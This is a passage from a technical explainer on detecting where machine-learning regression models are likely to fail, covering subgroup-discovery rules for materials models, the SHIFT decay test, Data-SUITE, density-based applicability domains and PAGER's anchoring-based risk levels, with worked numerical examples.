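Readable rules that describe whole regions of inputs can show what the risky ones have in common, which a separate error prediction for each input does not. *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* (Sutton, Boley and colleagues, 2020) uses such rules, though for kernel regression models, which predict from similarity to the training examples, and not for deep networks. The models predicted the formation energy, a measure of stability, of oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium that might serve as transparent electrical conductors. They were trained on 2,400 materials and tested on 600. Three models that encode crystal structures in different ways had average errors between 14.1 and 14.7 millielectronvolts (meV) per metal atom, so the average gave no reason to prefer one.

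The researchers used subgroup discovery, which searches a table for rows that meet a few simple conditions and have unusual values in a chosen column. Here the column holds the model's error on each material, and the search looks for conditions under which the error is small. It picks the rule with the highest impact:

impact = (share of materials that satisfy the rule) × (average error overall − average error among those materials)

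For the MBTR model, which describes a crystal by its element counts and the distances between its atoms, the rule has three conditions. The unit cell, the block that repeats to form the crystal, must contain at least 50 atoms. The angle between its two longest edges must be at most 98.83°. The average distance between neighbouring aluminium and oxygen atoms must be at most 2.06 ångströms.

Of the materials that the search had not used, 44% satisfied this rule. Their average error was 7.6 meV, compared with 14.2 meV for the whole test set, which implies an average of about 19 meV for the materials that did not satisfy it. When choosing the most stable structure, an error above 24.9 meV (half the average gap between the most stable structure and the next) could put the wrong structure first. Errors this large occurred for 12.8% of the whole test set, but for only 1.7% of the materials that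 satisfied the rule.

Multiplying the two terms keeps the search from choosing a tiny region with very small errors. With the figures above, the rule has an impact of 0.44 × (14.2 − 7.6) = 2.9. A rule that covered 10% of the materials with an average error of 2 would have an impact of 0.10 × 12.2 = 1.2. The actual search used errors relative to the true value, because absolute errors depend more on the size of the target. Using absolute errors would have produced rules that mainly select materials with particular energies.

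| Model | Average error, all test materials (meV) | Average error inside its rule (meV) | Share inside its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 7.6 | 44% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 10.2 | 52% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 11.7 | 78% |
| Averaged atomic properties | 65.5 | 60.2 | 85% |

The last row shows a deliberately crude model that ignores how the atoms are arranged. The search found no region where this model did much better than average, so the method does not find such a region for every model.

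A readable rule can also help researchers find the cause of the errors. The rule for SOAP, which describes the atoms around each atom up to a fixed distance, excluded unit cells whose longest edge was more than 3.87 times the shortest. Sutton and colleagues suspected that the fixed distance, 10 ångströms, was the cause. When they raised it to 30, more than the longest edge in the dataset, this condition disappeared from the rule. An error predictor might have given the same materials high scores, but its output would not have shown why.

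### Groups that look risky by chance

A search over many groups will find some with unusual errors even if the model is equally reliable everywhere. *Latent Monotonic Feature Discovery for Structural Health Monitoring* notes that the search space in subgroup discovery is exponentially large. With 20 features, four possible cut-offs per feature and two directions per cut-off, there are 160 conditions. There are about 670,000 ways to choose three of them, although many are redundant.

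When an analyst searches many groups for the one with the highest error, chance alone can make that group look much riskier than the rest. Suppose the model's average error is 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and no group is riskier than any other. The average over 25 inputs then has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2. If the analyst examines 1,000 unrelated groups of 25 and the averages roughly follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above 10, at 16.5. The analyst would report a group with a 65% higher error, but on new examples from that group the average would be about 10.

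The simplest protection is to test a rule on labelled examples not used in the search. Sutton and colleagues searched for rules on 500 of their test materials and measured the error on the other 100. They did this six times, setting aside a different 100 each time, and kept the rule that came up most often. The rule for MBTR came up in four of the six searches. Its average error was 7.6 meV both on the materials used in the search and on those set aside, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

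Confirming a rule supports its error rate but doesn't show that it is the only or best description. In *Coherent collections of rules describing exceptional materials* (2025), Foppa and Scheffler searched for unusual material properties, not model errors, and found that many groups typically score almost equally well. They recommend examining a range of rules with different balances between size and exceptionality. An engineer who infers a cause from one rule should check whether rules with similar scores use the same features.

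If several rules are tested at the confirmation stage, the threshold for accepting each one must be stricter. With 100 harmless rules and a 5% chance of a false finding for each, about five will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of rules, so each of the 100 must pass at 0.05%. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but detecting a real difference then takes many more examples. The correction is unnecessary if one rule is chosen on the search data and only that rule is tested for confirmation.

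### Groups where performance has declined

Many methods also search for groups, often called error slices, on which a model does badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these methods estimate the error for each group but do not statistically test whether it could be due to chance. The paper's framework, SHIFT, tests whether a model has become much worse for some group after moving to a new setting, such as another hospital. All the paper's experiments concern classification, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

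The user first sets the minimum group size to consider and the smallest performance decline to flag. SHIFT then checks for declines caused by covariate shift and by concept shift (which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift). For any group, the total rise in average loss is the sum of these two effects.

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of easy inputs, with an average loss of 2, and hard inputs, with an average loss of 10. The group's average loss is 6. In the new setting, three quarters of the inputs are hard, which alone raises the average to 8. If the relation between input and target has also changed, so that hard inputs now have an average loss of 14, the group's average becomes 11. Covariate shift then accounts for 2 points of the 5-point increase and outcome shift for 3.

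To look for outcome shift, SHIFT trains one error predictor on labelled data from the old setting and another on labelled data from the new one. It puts the inputs whose predicted loss has risen by more than the tolerance into one candidate group, then tests on held-out data whether that group's loss has actually risen that much. Using separate data to find and test the group keeps the rate of false findings near its 5% target, at least in large samples.

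If this test finds a decline, a second stage looks for the features responsible. It tests whether a change in a few features could explain the decline in every sufficiently large group, and keeps each explanation that the data do not rule out. This second stage is logically weaker because a small dataset may not be enough to rule out a wrong explanation.

In simulations with 8,000 examples from each setting, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one group in 56% of runs, while two general tests for differences between datasets detected it in 26% and 6%. SHIFT detected covariate shift in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for the best alternative. Because SHIFT missed the harmful outcome shift in nearly half the runs, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that every group is safe.

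In one case study, Singh and colleagues examined a classifier that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. The second stage pointed to the number of emergency visits. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the decline from covariate shift was no longer significant.

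Another classifier predicted who has public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana than in Nebraska, and 19.4 points lower in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Updating the classifier only for the group and features that SHIFT identified worked slightly better than retraining it for everyone, although the margins of error overlapped.

None of these results shows how well SHIFT works for regression. Its first-stage tests could use squared or absolute error, since they require only a numerical loss. The second-stage test for outcome shift uses the probability that the target equals 1, so it would need a new definition for a continuous target.

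### Regions without labelled errors

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they leave the same regions empty. In the earlier parabola example, neither the training set nor a held-out set from the same source has examples between 2.25 and 3.01, where the target drops by 20. A network that fits the parabola well makes almost no error on any held-out example, so the error predictor learns to return values near zero, although the correct value at x = 2.5 is 400, the square of 20.

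Adding density as an input would not help here. It would identify 2.5 as a sparse location, but the error predictor has no examples of large errors at low density, so it cannot learn that sparse locations are risky.

Rules have the same problem. The rule for MBTR requires at least 50 atoms but sets no upper limit. A unit cell with 10,000 atoms could satisfy it, but the dataset contains nothing close to that size, so the average error of 7.6 meV would not indicate the model's error on such a crystal.

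One remedy is to create gaps in the training data on purpose. For their image classifiers, Lahlou and colleagues made five versions of the training set, each without two of the ten kinds of object. They trained a classifier on each version and used its losses on the missing kinds as examples of losses on unfamiliar inputs. In regression, one could similarly leave out whole engines or a band of temperatures. This gives the error predictor more relevant training examples than a random split does, but an artificial gap may be easier to fill than the real one. If someone withheld the examples between 1 and 1.5 in the parabola example, a smooth network would still predict well there, and the error predictor would learn to expect small errors in gaps.

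Only labelled examples from between 2.25 and 3.01 would reveal the drop. A handful might be enough to train the error predictor in this simple case, but they could also be used to retrain the main model, which would reduce the need to predict its errors. Lahlou and colleagues use each new label for both purposes when data arrive over time. They first record the current model's error on the new example, then add the example to the training set.

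A change that affects many inputs at once is harder still for a detector trained on old errors, because those errors may no longer apply. *When Alpha Breaks* therefore combines DEUP's score for each stock with a separate switch for the entire trading strategy. SHIFT deals with such changes directly, but it needs labelled data from the new setting (6,515 examples in the hospital study and 12,000 in the insurance study). By the time those labels arrive, users may already have acted on many wrong predictions. For example, if a model predicts the strength of concrete after a year, the first labels from a new mix take a year to arrive.

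## Can failures be foreseen from the inputs alone?

An error predictor needs labelled examples, which may arrive late or not at all. Other detectors need no labels because they only compare a new input with the training inputs. They can flag inputs from the first day of use, even in regions where nobody has measured the model's error. But they only measure how unfamiliar an input is, and a model can predict accurately on an unfamiliar input or make a large error on a familiar one.

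### Data-SUITE

The features in a table of data are usually related, so a short summary of a row is often enough to work out roughly what each feature should be. Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, use this to find inputs whose features do not go together as they do in the training set. The method has four steps:

1. Generate extra examples. A copula is a statistical model of how features vary together, kept separate from how each one varies on its own. Data-SUITE fits a type that builds the joint distribution from pairs of features, then draws as many artificial examples from it as there are real ones.
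2. Compress the examples. After rescaling every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of features that vary most. Data-SUITE keeps half as many sums as there were features.
3. Reconstruct each feature. For every feature, a separate decision tree learns to predict its value from the compressed example.
4. Turn each reconstruction into an interval with conformal prediction. A further model predicts the typical size σᵢ(x) of the reconstruction error for feature i. On calibration data, the method divides each actual error by this predicted size and takes the 95% quantile of the ratios, ε.

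If rᵢ(x) is the reconstruction of feature i, its interval is

rᵢ(x) ± ε σᵢ(x)

An input is inconsistent if more than half of its features fall outside their intervals. An input's uncertainty is the width of each interval divided by the range of that feature, averaged over all features. Neither measure involves the target or the prediction model, so an input gets the same result whichever model is used.

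The intervals should contain 95% of the feature values of inputs that resemble the calibration data. Some calibration examples come from the copula, so the guarantee holds for real inputs only as far as the copula reproduces them. It also covers only the feature values, not the prediction error.

### An example with two features

The power plant's training records contain hot, dry days and cool, damp ones. Let t and h be the rescaled temperature and humidity, and suppose they follow a bell curve with a correlation of −0.9. Halving the number of features from two leaves one number, which here is proportional to t − h. The best reconstruction from it is (t − h)/2 for the temperature and −(t − h)/2 for the humidity. Both reconstructions are off by |t + h|/2. Since hot days are usually dry, t + h is usually close to zero, and 95% of these errors are below about 0.44. For simplicity, let every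 interval be the reconstruction plus or minus 0.44.

| Day | t | h | Interval for t | Interval for h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry | 1.5 | −1.3 | 0.96 to 1.84 | −1.84 to −0.96 | Both inside |
| Hot and damp | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.44 to 0.44 | Both outside |

The hot, damp day is inconsistent, although neither its temperature nor its humidity is unusual by itself. Data-SUITE's decision trees would approximate these straight lines in steps. Because trees do not continue a trend beyond their training data, they would also flag an extreme heatwave with t = 5 and h = −5, which the straight lines reconstruct perfectly.

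If the interval widths vary, so does the uncertainty. With an ε of 2 and a range of 6 for each feature, a σᵢ(x) of 0.22 for both features gives intervals 0.88 wide and an uncertainty of 0.88/6, or about 0.15. A σᵢ(x) of 0.6 gives intervals 2.4 wide and an uncertainty of 0.4. The width depends only on the compressed input. The hot, damp day and an average day with t = h = 0 both compress to zero, so they have the same uncertainty, and only the inconsistency check can distinguish them.

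### How Data-SUITE's groups relate to error

Seedat and colleagues tested the groups on artificial data with three correlated features. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples to predict the third feature from the other two, then added random noise to some of the 1,000 test examples. The table gives the model's mean squared error.

| Test examples with added noise | Held-out clean data | All test examples | 100 most certain | Inconsistent |
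|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.067 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.595 |
| 25% | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.889 | 0.197 | 2.322 |

When 10% of the examples were noisy, the model's error on the 100 most certain inputs was almost as low as on clean data, while its error on the inconsistent inputs was nearly nine times as large. When 50% were noisy, even the most certain group had almost three times the error on clean data.

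Ranking the same examples by the uncertainty of the prediction worked less well. With 10% noise, the best of five such methods, an ensemble, had an error of 0.143 on its 100 most certain inputs. Seedat and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the features is generally the better guide. When they applied the same five methods to the features instead of the prediction, all five improved with 10% noise, but only three did with 25% or 50%.

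The test suits Data-SUITE, because added noise breaks the correlations that the reconstruction relies on. The prediction model was also linear, not a deep network. The paper's tests on real data all use classifiers. In one, a model trained on American prostate cancer patients predicted deaths among British ones. Its accuracy was on average 11 percentage points higher for patients Data-SUITE ranked as certain than for those it ranked as uncertain. With the next best method, the difference was 8 points.

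Seedat and colleagues built Data-SUITE for odd regions inside the training distribution, such as an under-represented group of patients. Four standard detectors of outliers and out-of-distribution inputs flagged few of the same examples, with an overlap of 1% to 18%. A region with no training data is a different problem. If mild days were missing from the power plant's records, a mild day of average humidity would lie in a gap, but a straight-line reconstruction would still fit it perfectly. Tests on such gaps therefore go beyond Data-SUITE's original purpose, including those in which Thiagarajan and colleagues use it as a baseline for PAGER.

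### Density in a network's feature space

Reconstructing every feature is impractical for images, where each pixel is a feature. Many detectors instead use the prediction network to compress the input. Its earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector g(x), and its last layers compute the prediction from that list. In the networks that Gustafsson and colleagues tested on 64-by-64-pixel images, g(x) has 512 numbers.

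A Gaussian mixture describes the feature vectors of the training set as a sum of K bell curves:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(g(x); μₖ, Σₖ)

Each bell curve has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which sets its width in every direction. The score is −p(x), so it is high where training features are sparse. Gustafsson and colleagues used four bell curves and let each stretch in any direction, so with 512 features each covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. The detector must estimate these from 6,592 to 20,614 training images.

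With a single bell curve, the density falls as exp(−D²/2), where

D² = (g(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ)

and D is called the Mahalanobis distance. It counts a deviation as large if the training data vary little in that direction. If temperature and humidity serve directly as the feature vector, the hot, dry day in the example has a D² of 2.3 and the hot, damp day has a D² of 45, although both are about 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance.

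The nearest-neighbour score avoids assuming any shape for the distribution. It is the average distance from the new feature vector to the k closest ones in the training set:

s(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ dist(g(x), g(xⱼ)), summed over the k nearest training examples xⱼ

Gustafsson and colleagues used k = 10 and measured distance by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A feature vector that points in a usual direction but is ten times too long would therefore count as familiar. *PGTuner* (2025), which tunes data structures for similarity search, uses nearest-neighbour distance to check inputs to a regression model. The paper rejects a common alternative, the highest class probability, because a regression model has no classes, and rejects density models because of their assumptions and the computation they require.

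Gustafsson and colleagues set the cut-off for each score at its 95% quantile on the validation images, which come from the same source as the training images. In their cell-counting dataset, 100 of the 2,000 validation images score above it. This procedure requires no labels, but it means that about 5% of new images from the same source will trigger an alarm, whether the network's worst error is half a cell or fifty cells. A higher alarm rate suggests that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't show that the predictions have become worse. In the same study, the mixture score kept interval coverage near its target under artificial shifts but improved it only slightly on real-world data.

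### Kernel density and the domain of a model

Chemists and materials scientists call the region where a model is reliable its applicability domain. One simple way to define it is by the tightest convex boundary around the training data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that if the training examples lie on a circle, this boundary also encloses the empty middle. If risk is judged instead by distance to the nearest training example, an input close to one stray example can look as safe as an input close to hundreds.

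They use a kernel density estimate instead, which places a small hill of fixed width on each training example and adds up the heights. With their choice of hill, the density is proportional to

KDE(x) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − |x − xᵢ|²/b²)

where the xᵢ are the rescaled training inputs and the bandwidth b is the radius of a hill. They convert this into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / (highest KDE at any training example)

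Suppose there are three training examples, at 0, 0.5 and 1, and b is 1. The density is highest at 0.5, where the hills add up to 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5. Only one hill reaches an input at 1.5, so the density there is 0.75 and d = 1 − 0.75/2.5 = 0.7. At both 2 and 10, the density is zero and d is 1, so this score cannot rank inputs by how far outside the data they lie, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance can.

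The bandwidth determines which gaps the score detects. In the parabola example, the ensemble's members agreed on a wrong answer at x = 2.5, where the nearest training examples on either side are at 2.25 and 3.01. With a bandwidth of 0.2, no hill reaches this point because the closer example is 0.25 away, so d is 1 and the detector can raise an alarm. With a bandwidth of 1 and training examples spread evenly on both sides, extending well beyond the gap, the density at this point is about 47% of its highest value, so d is only 0.53. Schultz and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour procedure to choose the bandwidth for each dataset.

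Their cut-off depends on measured errors, unlike a validation percentile. They repeatedly held out whole clusters of similar examples, trained on the rest, and recorded d and the prediction error for each held-out example. They counted an example as in-domain if its absolute error was smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the targets, which is roughly the average error of a model that always predicts the mean. They then chose the cut-off on d with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain) and recall (the share of in-domain inputs that the detector accepts), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

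The table shows the results for ensembles of neural networks trained on resampled data.

| Dataset | In-domain among all inputs | In-domain among accepted inputs | In-domain inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman (synthetic) | 71% | 98% | 89% |
| Fluence | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Diffusion | 53% | 85% | 86% |
| Steel strength | 49% | 64% | 80% |
| Superconductors | 57% | 57% | 100% |

On the first three datasets, the cut-off removed most of the large errors and kept most of the good predictions. These results are somewhat optimistic because the same held-out examples were used to choose the cut-off and to measure its performance. On the superconductors, the detector accepted almost every input. The same happened in 7 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model type. The F1 score can favour this outcome. If 62% of inputs are in-domain, a detector that accepts every input has a precision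 of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77 without rejecting any. Schultz and colleagues advise users in this position to choose a cut-off that meets a minimum precision.

The results also depend on how a large error is defined. With tree-based models on the synthetic dataset, 93% of accepted inputs were in-domain under the original limit of one mean absolute deviation. Few predictions met a limit one hundredth as large, and only 19% of accepted inputs were then in-domain. Density separated poor predictions from reasonable ones but did not show which of the reasonable ones were excellent.

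Because single errors depend partly on chance, Schultz and colleagues also grouped inputs with similar values of d and compared the groups' typical errors. A cut-off on d then separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 cases, though they warn that the grouping and the choice of cut-off may have led to overfitting. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) sets such cut-offs for models of 33 material properties, so that users get a domain label with every new prediction.

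### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

None of these scores uses the true values, so they do not change when those values change. Schultz and colleagues show this by shuffling the target values among the training examples. The model can then learn nothing and its errors are large everywhere, but every value of d stays the same because the inputs have not changed. Concept shift, as with the ageing air-quality sensor, has a similar effect.

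A model can still predict accurately on an unfamiliar input if the trend it learned continues there or if the unusual feature is irrelevant. Suppose a target equals twice the first feature and a model has learned this exactly. An extreme value of a second, unrelated feature increases the input's distance from the training data without changing the error. In *phepy*, a benchmark for such detectors, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) describe the error outside the training domain as "potentially unbounded". The lack of a known limit on the error is a good reason for caution in a safety-critical system but a poor basis for ranking inputs by expected error.

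Calculating a density score from a network's features reduces false alarms about irrelevant changes, because the network tends to discard whatever did not help it predict the training targets. It can also hide a failure. If a new input has the same feature vector as a training example, both get the same prediction and the same density score. When their true values differ, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, and no score calculated from the feature vector can show which.

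Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrate this loss of information with classifiers. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, was 0.537. This is barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

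Irrelevant features caused further errors. Li and colleagues studied classifiers trained on a large collection of photographs. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and directions chosen for one kind of unfamiliar picture worked worse for others. A regression network has the same difficulty in principle, because nobody knows beforehand which part of the feature vector will distinguish the next unfamiliar input from familiar ones.

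Tests on regression data can also measure how well these detectors separate groups of inputs rather than how well they predict failure. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) adds three regression datasets, including Californian house prices and wine quality, to the usual classification benchmarks. The paper splits each dataset at a value of the target, treats one group as unfamiliar, and measures how well the detector can use the features to tell the two groups apart. On the housing data, a high AUROC would show that the detector can tell expensive districts from cheap ones, but not how wrong a model trained on one group would be about prices in the other.

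## How does PAGER sort inputs into four risk levels?

PAGER, short for Principled Analysis of Generalization Errors in Regressors, gives every input two scores. One is the model's uncertainty, which can be low where the model is wrong. The other is a non-conformity score, which measures how badly an input fits the pattern of the training data. Data-SUITE and the density scores measure fit from the inputs alone, whereas PAGER's score also uses the regression model and the training targets. Both scores come from a single network and require no labelled examples beyond the training set. Thiagarajan and colleagues first proposed combining the scores in a workshop paper, *Characterizing Risk Regimes for Safe Deployment of Deep Regression Models*, and presented the full method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

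### Anchoring

Both scores rely on anchoring, a way of training in which the network receives each input x as a pair:

[r, x − r]

Here r is a reference, a randomly chosen training example, and x − r is the input minus that reference. Suppose the power plant's model has to learn that a 30 °C day goes with an output of 450 megawatts. If the reference is a 12 °C day, the pair is [12, 18], and if it is a 35 °C day, the pair is [35, −5]. The target is 450 in both cases. The two entries always add up to 30, so the pair contains all the information in the original input.

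Training pairs each input with many different references, and the network learns to give nearly the same prediction for all of them. It could do this by adding the two entries and working from the sum, but it only has to fit the training pairs. Its prediction on unfamiliar inputs may therefore change with the reference, and PAGER measures how much.

An ordinary network needs few changes for this. At each training step, the software shuffles a copy of the current batch, pairs each input with a shuffled one as its reference, and joins the reference to the difference between the two. The first layer must accept twice as many values (six channels instead of three for a colour image), but the other layers stay the same.

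### Why shifting the data changes what a network learns

Anchoring grew out of an experiment in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (2022). Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained several networks from identical starting weights, but subtracted a different constant c from each network's inputs. The networks learned slightly different functions, even though a constant shift leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. In regions without training examples, their predictions diverged much like those of a deep ensemble.

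The paper explains this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. For a simple network with two layers and inputs of length 1, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = u (π − arccos u) / 2π

where u is the dot product of x and x′, or the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the zero point. A shift moves the data relative to the zero point and so changes the angles.

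The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so u and K are both 0. Subtracting c = (−1, 0) turns them into (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are as far apart as before, but the angle between them is now 45°. Once both are rescaled to length 1, u is 0.71 and K is 0.27, so a training step on one input now affects the other. If the kernel depended only on the distance between inputs, it would have stayed the same, and all the shifted networks would have learned the same function.

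The kernel also shows where the predictions can diverge. For an infinitely wide network that learns in very small steps, the final prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network before training, and X and Y are the training inputs and targets. At a training input, the second term equals the gap between the target and the untrained network's output, so f returns the target for any kernel. At other inputs, the second term depends on the kernel and therefore on the shift. Real networks have a finite width, and the paper's derivation for shifted data uses further approximations, so this argument explains why the spread tends to grow with distance from the training data but doesn't guarantee that it will.

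### Forward anchoring

Training one network per shift takes as much computation as training an ordinary ensemble. The 2022 paper's method, Δ-UQ, replaces these networks with one anchored network. Because the reference is part of the input, changing the reference has an effect similar to changing the shift. For a test input x and K references from the training set, the prediction and its uncertainty are

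m(x) = (1/K) Σₖ F([rₖ, x − rₖ])

s(x) = √( Σₖ (F([rₖ, x − rₖ]) − m(x))² / (K − 1) )

where F is the anchored network. If four references give 448, 450, 450 and 452 megawatts, the prediction is 450 and the uncertainty is 1.6. PAGER uses s(x) as the first of its two scores.

Thiagarajan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 references are usually enough. They also note that training pushes a single network towards the same answer for every reference, so its predictions vary less than those of separately trained networks. In a small example with 20 training points, the single network's uncertainty still closely matched that of 20 shifted networks. For images, they had to make the task harder by cropping, blurring or recolouring the references at every tenth training step. Doing this more often made the predictions worse, and doing it less often made the uncertainties slightly worse.

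Δ-UQ was compared with four other methods on nine small regression datasets, with each method scored by the probability it assigned to the true test values. Δ-UQ had the best average rank, 2.0, compared with 2.4 for the runner-up and 3.6 for an ensemble, but it came first on only three datasets. The test sets were random samples of the same data, so they contained no deliberate gaps. In another test, uncertainty estimates guided a search for the highest point of a function, starting from only 5 or 10 known values. Δ-UQ did best on all 20 functions, which suggests that its uncertainty is informative when data are sparse.

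Like an ensemble's spread, however, s(x) is close to zero if all the references lead to the same wrong prediction.

### Reverse anchoring and Score 1

For a second score, PAGER swaps the roles of the two inputs. The test input becomes the reference, and the network has to predict the target of a training example r:

F([x, r − x])

Since the training target yᵣ is known, the error of this prediction is known too, even though the true value for x is not. Score 1 is the largest such error over the training examples:

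Score 1(x) = maxᵣ |yᵣ − F([x, r − x])|

Suppose the 30 °C day is a new input. To predict the output on a 12 °C training day, the network receives the pair [30, −18]. If the known output on that day is 470 megawatts and the network returns 468, the error is 2. If the errors for two more training days are 1 and 9, Score 1 is 9.

In training, the first entry of the pair, the reference, is always a training example. When a test input is used as the reference instead, the network should recover the training targets almost exactly if the input resembles the training examples, but it may not if the input is unfamiliar. Score 1 can therefore get useful errors from training examples, even though the ordinary training errors that an error predictor learns from are almost all tiny.

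Thiagarajan and colleagues give another reason for adding this score. Far from the training data, the difference x − r is unusual for every reference r, so the spread is large for all inputs there and no longer ranks them reliably. Reverse anchoring compares the network's output with known values instead of with the network's other outputs.

Taking the maximum over a large training set would be slow, so the paper suggests using a random batch of about 100 examples. Its algorithm uses the same batch for all test inputs. This makes their scores comparable, since a maximum can only grow as examples are added, and the scores of two inputs could differ by chance if they were computed on different batches.

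A maximum is also sensitive to bad labels. Suppose one of the 100 training targets is wrong by 50 megawatts and the network has not memorised it. The error on that example will then be about 50 for every test input. An input whose other errors reach 9 and one whose other errors stay below 1 will both score about 50, and their ranking will depend on small differences in the error on the mislabelled example. A high percentile of the errors would be less sensitive to bad labels, but it would also ignore the few examples on which an unusual reference produces the largest errors.

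### Score 2

Score 1 works poorly on inputs that are very far from the training data. Both the reference and the differences are then unlike those seen in training, so the network's errors may be large for all such inputs, and their size no longer separates moderate risk from high. Score 2 therefore measures a distance between inputs instead of an error in the target. This is the distance the test input would have to move before the network, using the moved input as its reference, recovered the training targets.

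With x̄ for the moved input, the paper defines the score as

Score 2(x) = maxᵣ ‖x − x̄ᵣ‖

where x̄ᵣ is the x̄ that minimises |yᵣ − F([x̄, r − x̄])| + λ R(x̄)

The first term is the error on the training example r. The second keeps x̄ realistic, and the constant λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the search might find a meaningless input, such as an image of random dots, that happens to produce the right number.

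The realism term comes from an anchored autoencoder, A. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and this one learns from pairs of a reference and a difference. The term is

R(x̄) = ‖x̄ − A([x, x̄ − x])‖ + ‖x − A([x̄, x − x̄])‖

In the first part, A has to reproduce the moved input with the original as the reference. In the second, the two inputs switch roles. Since A has learned only from training data, it tends to fail on inputs unlike that data, which makes R large.

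The paper's algorithm listing computes something different from this equation. The equation uses a separate x̄ for each training example and takes the longest move. The listing starts a single x̄ at the test input, adjusts it in a fixed number of steps to reduce the average error over all training examples plus the realism term, and returns how far it has moved.

The two versions can rank inputs differently. Suppose a test input with one feature is at 5. The network recovers three training targets when x̄ is at 4.8, 4.6 and 2, and the error on each target grows in proportion to the distance from its point. Ignoring the realism term, the equation gives moves of 0.2, 0.4 and 3, and the score is the largest of these, 3. The listing finds the point with the smallest average distance to all three, which is 4.6, so the score is 0.4. A second input that has to move by 1 for every target scores 1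 in both versions, so it is less risky than the first by the equation but riskier by the listing. Anyone implementing the method from the paper has to choose between the two.

Score 2 also takes longer to compute than Score 1, which requires no search. For 1,000 inputs from the simplest test functions, Score 2 took 41 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1.6 seconds for Score 1. Score 2's values depend on how the features are scaled because it adds up distances along all of them.

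### From two scores to four levels

PAGER sorts the uncertainty and one of the two non-conformity scores into three bins each. The lowest quarter of values is low, the middle half is moderate and the highest quarter is high. The nine combinations map onto four risk levels:

| | Low non-conformity | Moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | ID | ID | Low risk |
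| Moderate uncertainty | Low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High uncertainty | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues justify the risk levels by the kinds of input they expect in each. When uncertainty and non-conformity are both low, the model should predict well. Low uncertainty with high non-conformity can occur where neighbouring inputs have very different targets, so they expect somewhat larger errors there. Inputs with moderate uncertainty are often out of support. The model may extrapolate well to those that fit the training pattern, which count as low risk, and less well to the others, which count as moderate risk. High uncertainty with low non-conformity also counts as moderate risk, because a model sometimes does reasonably well on out-of-distribution inputs. When both scores are high, there is no evidence that the model will behave predictably.

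The first two columns of the table are identical, so the 25th-percentile cut on non-conformity has no effect on the result. The uncertainty bin sets the starting risk level, and a non-conformity score in the highest quarter raises it by one level. Uncertainty therefore affects the result more than non-conformity does. An input in the lowest quarter of uncertainty is never rated above low risk, however badly it fits the training data.

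### How many inputs each level holds

The paper describes the cuts as "conditional quantile ranges", which probably means that PAGER first divides the inputs by uncertainty and then finds the non-conformity percentiles within each uncertainty bin. One reason to do this, noted elsewhere in the paper, is that the non-conformity scores have no common scale and behave differently in different data regimes. Comparing them only among inputs of similar uncertainty avoids some of the problem.

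On this reading the size of every level is fixed in advance. For 1,600 inputs, the counts are:

| | Low non-conformity | Moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty (400) | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Moderate uncertainty (800) | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| High uncertainty (400) | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The cells add up to 300 inputs at the ID level (18.75% of the batch), 700 at low risk (43.75%), 500 at moderate risk (31.25%) and 100 at high risk (6.25%).

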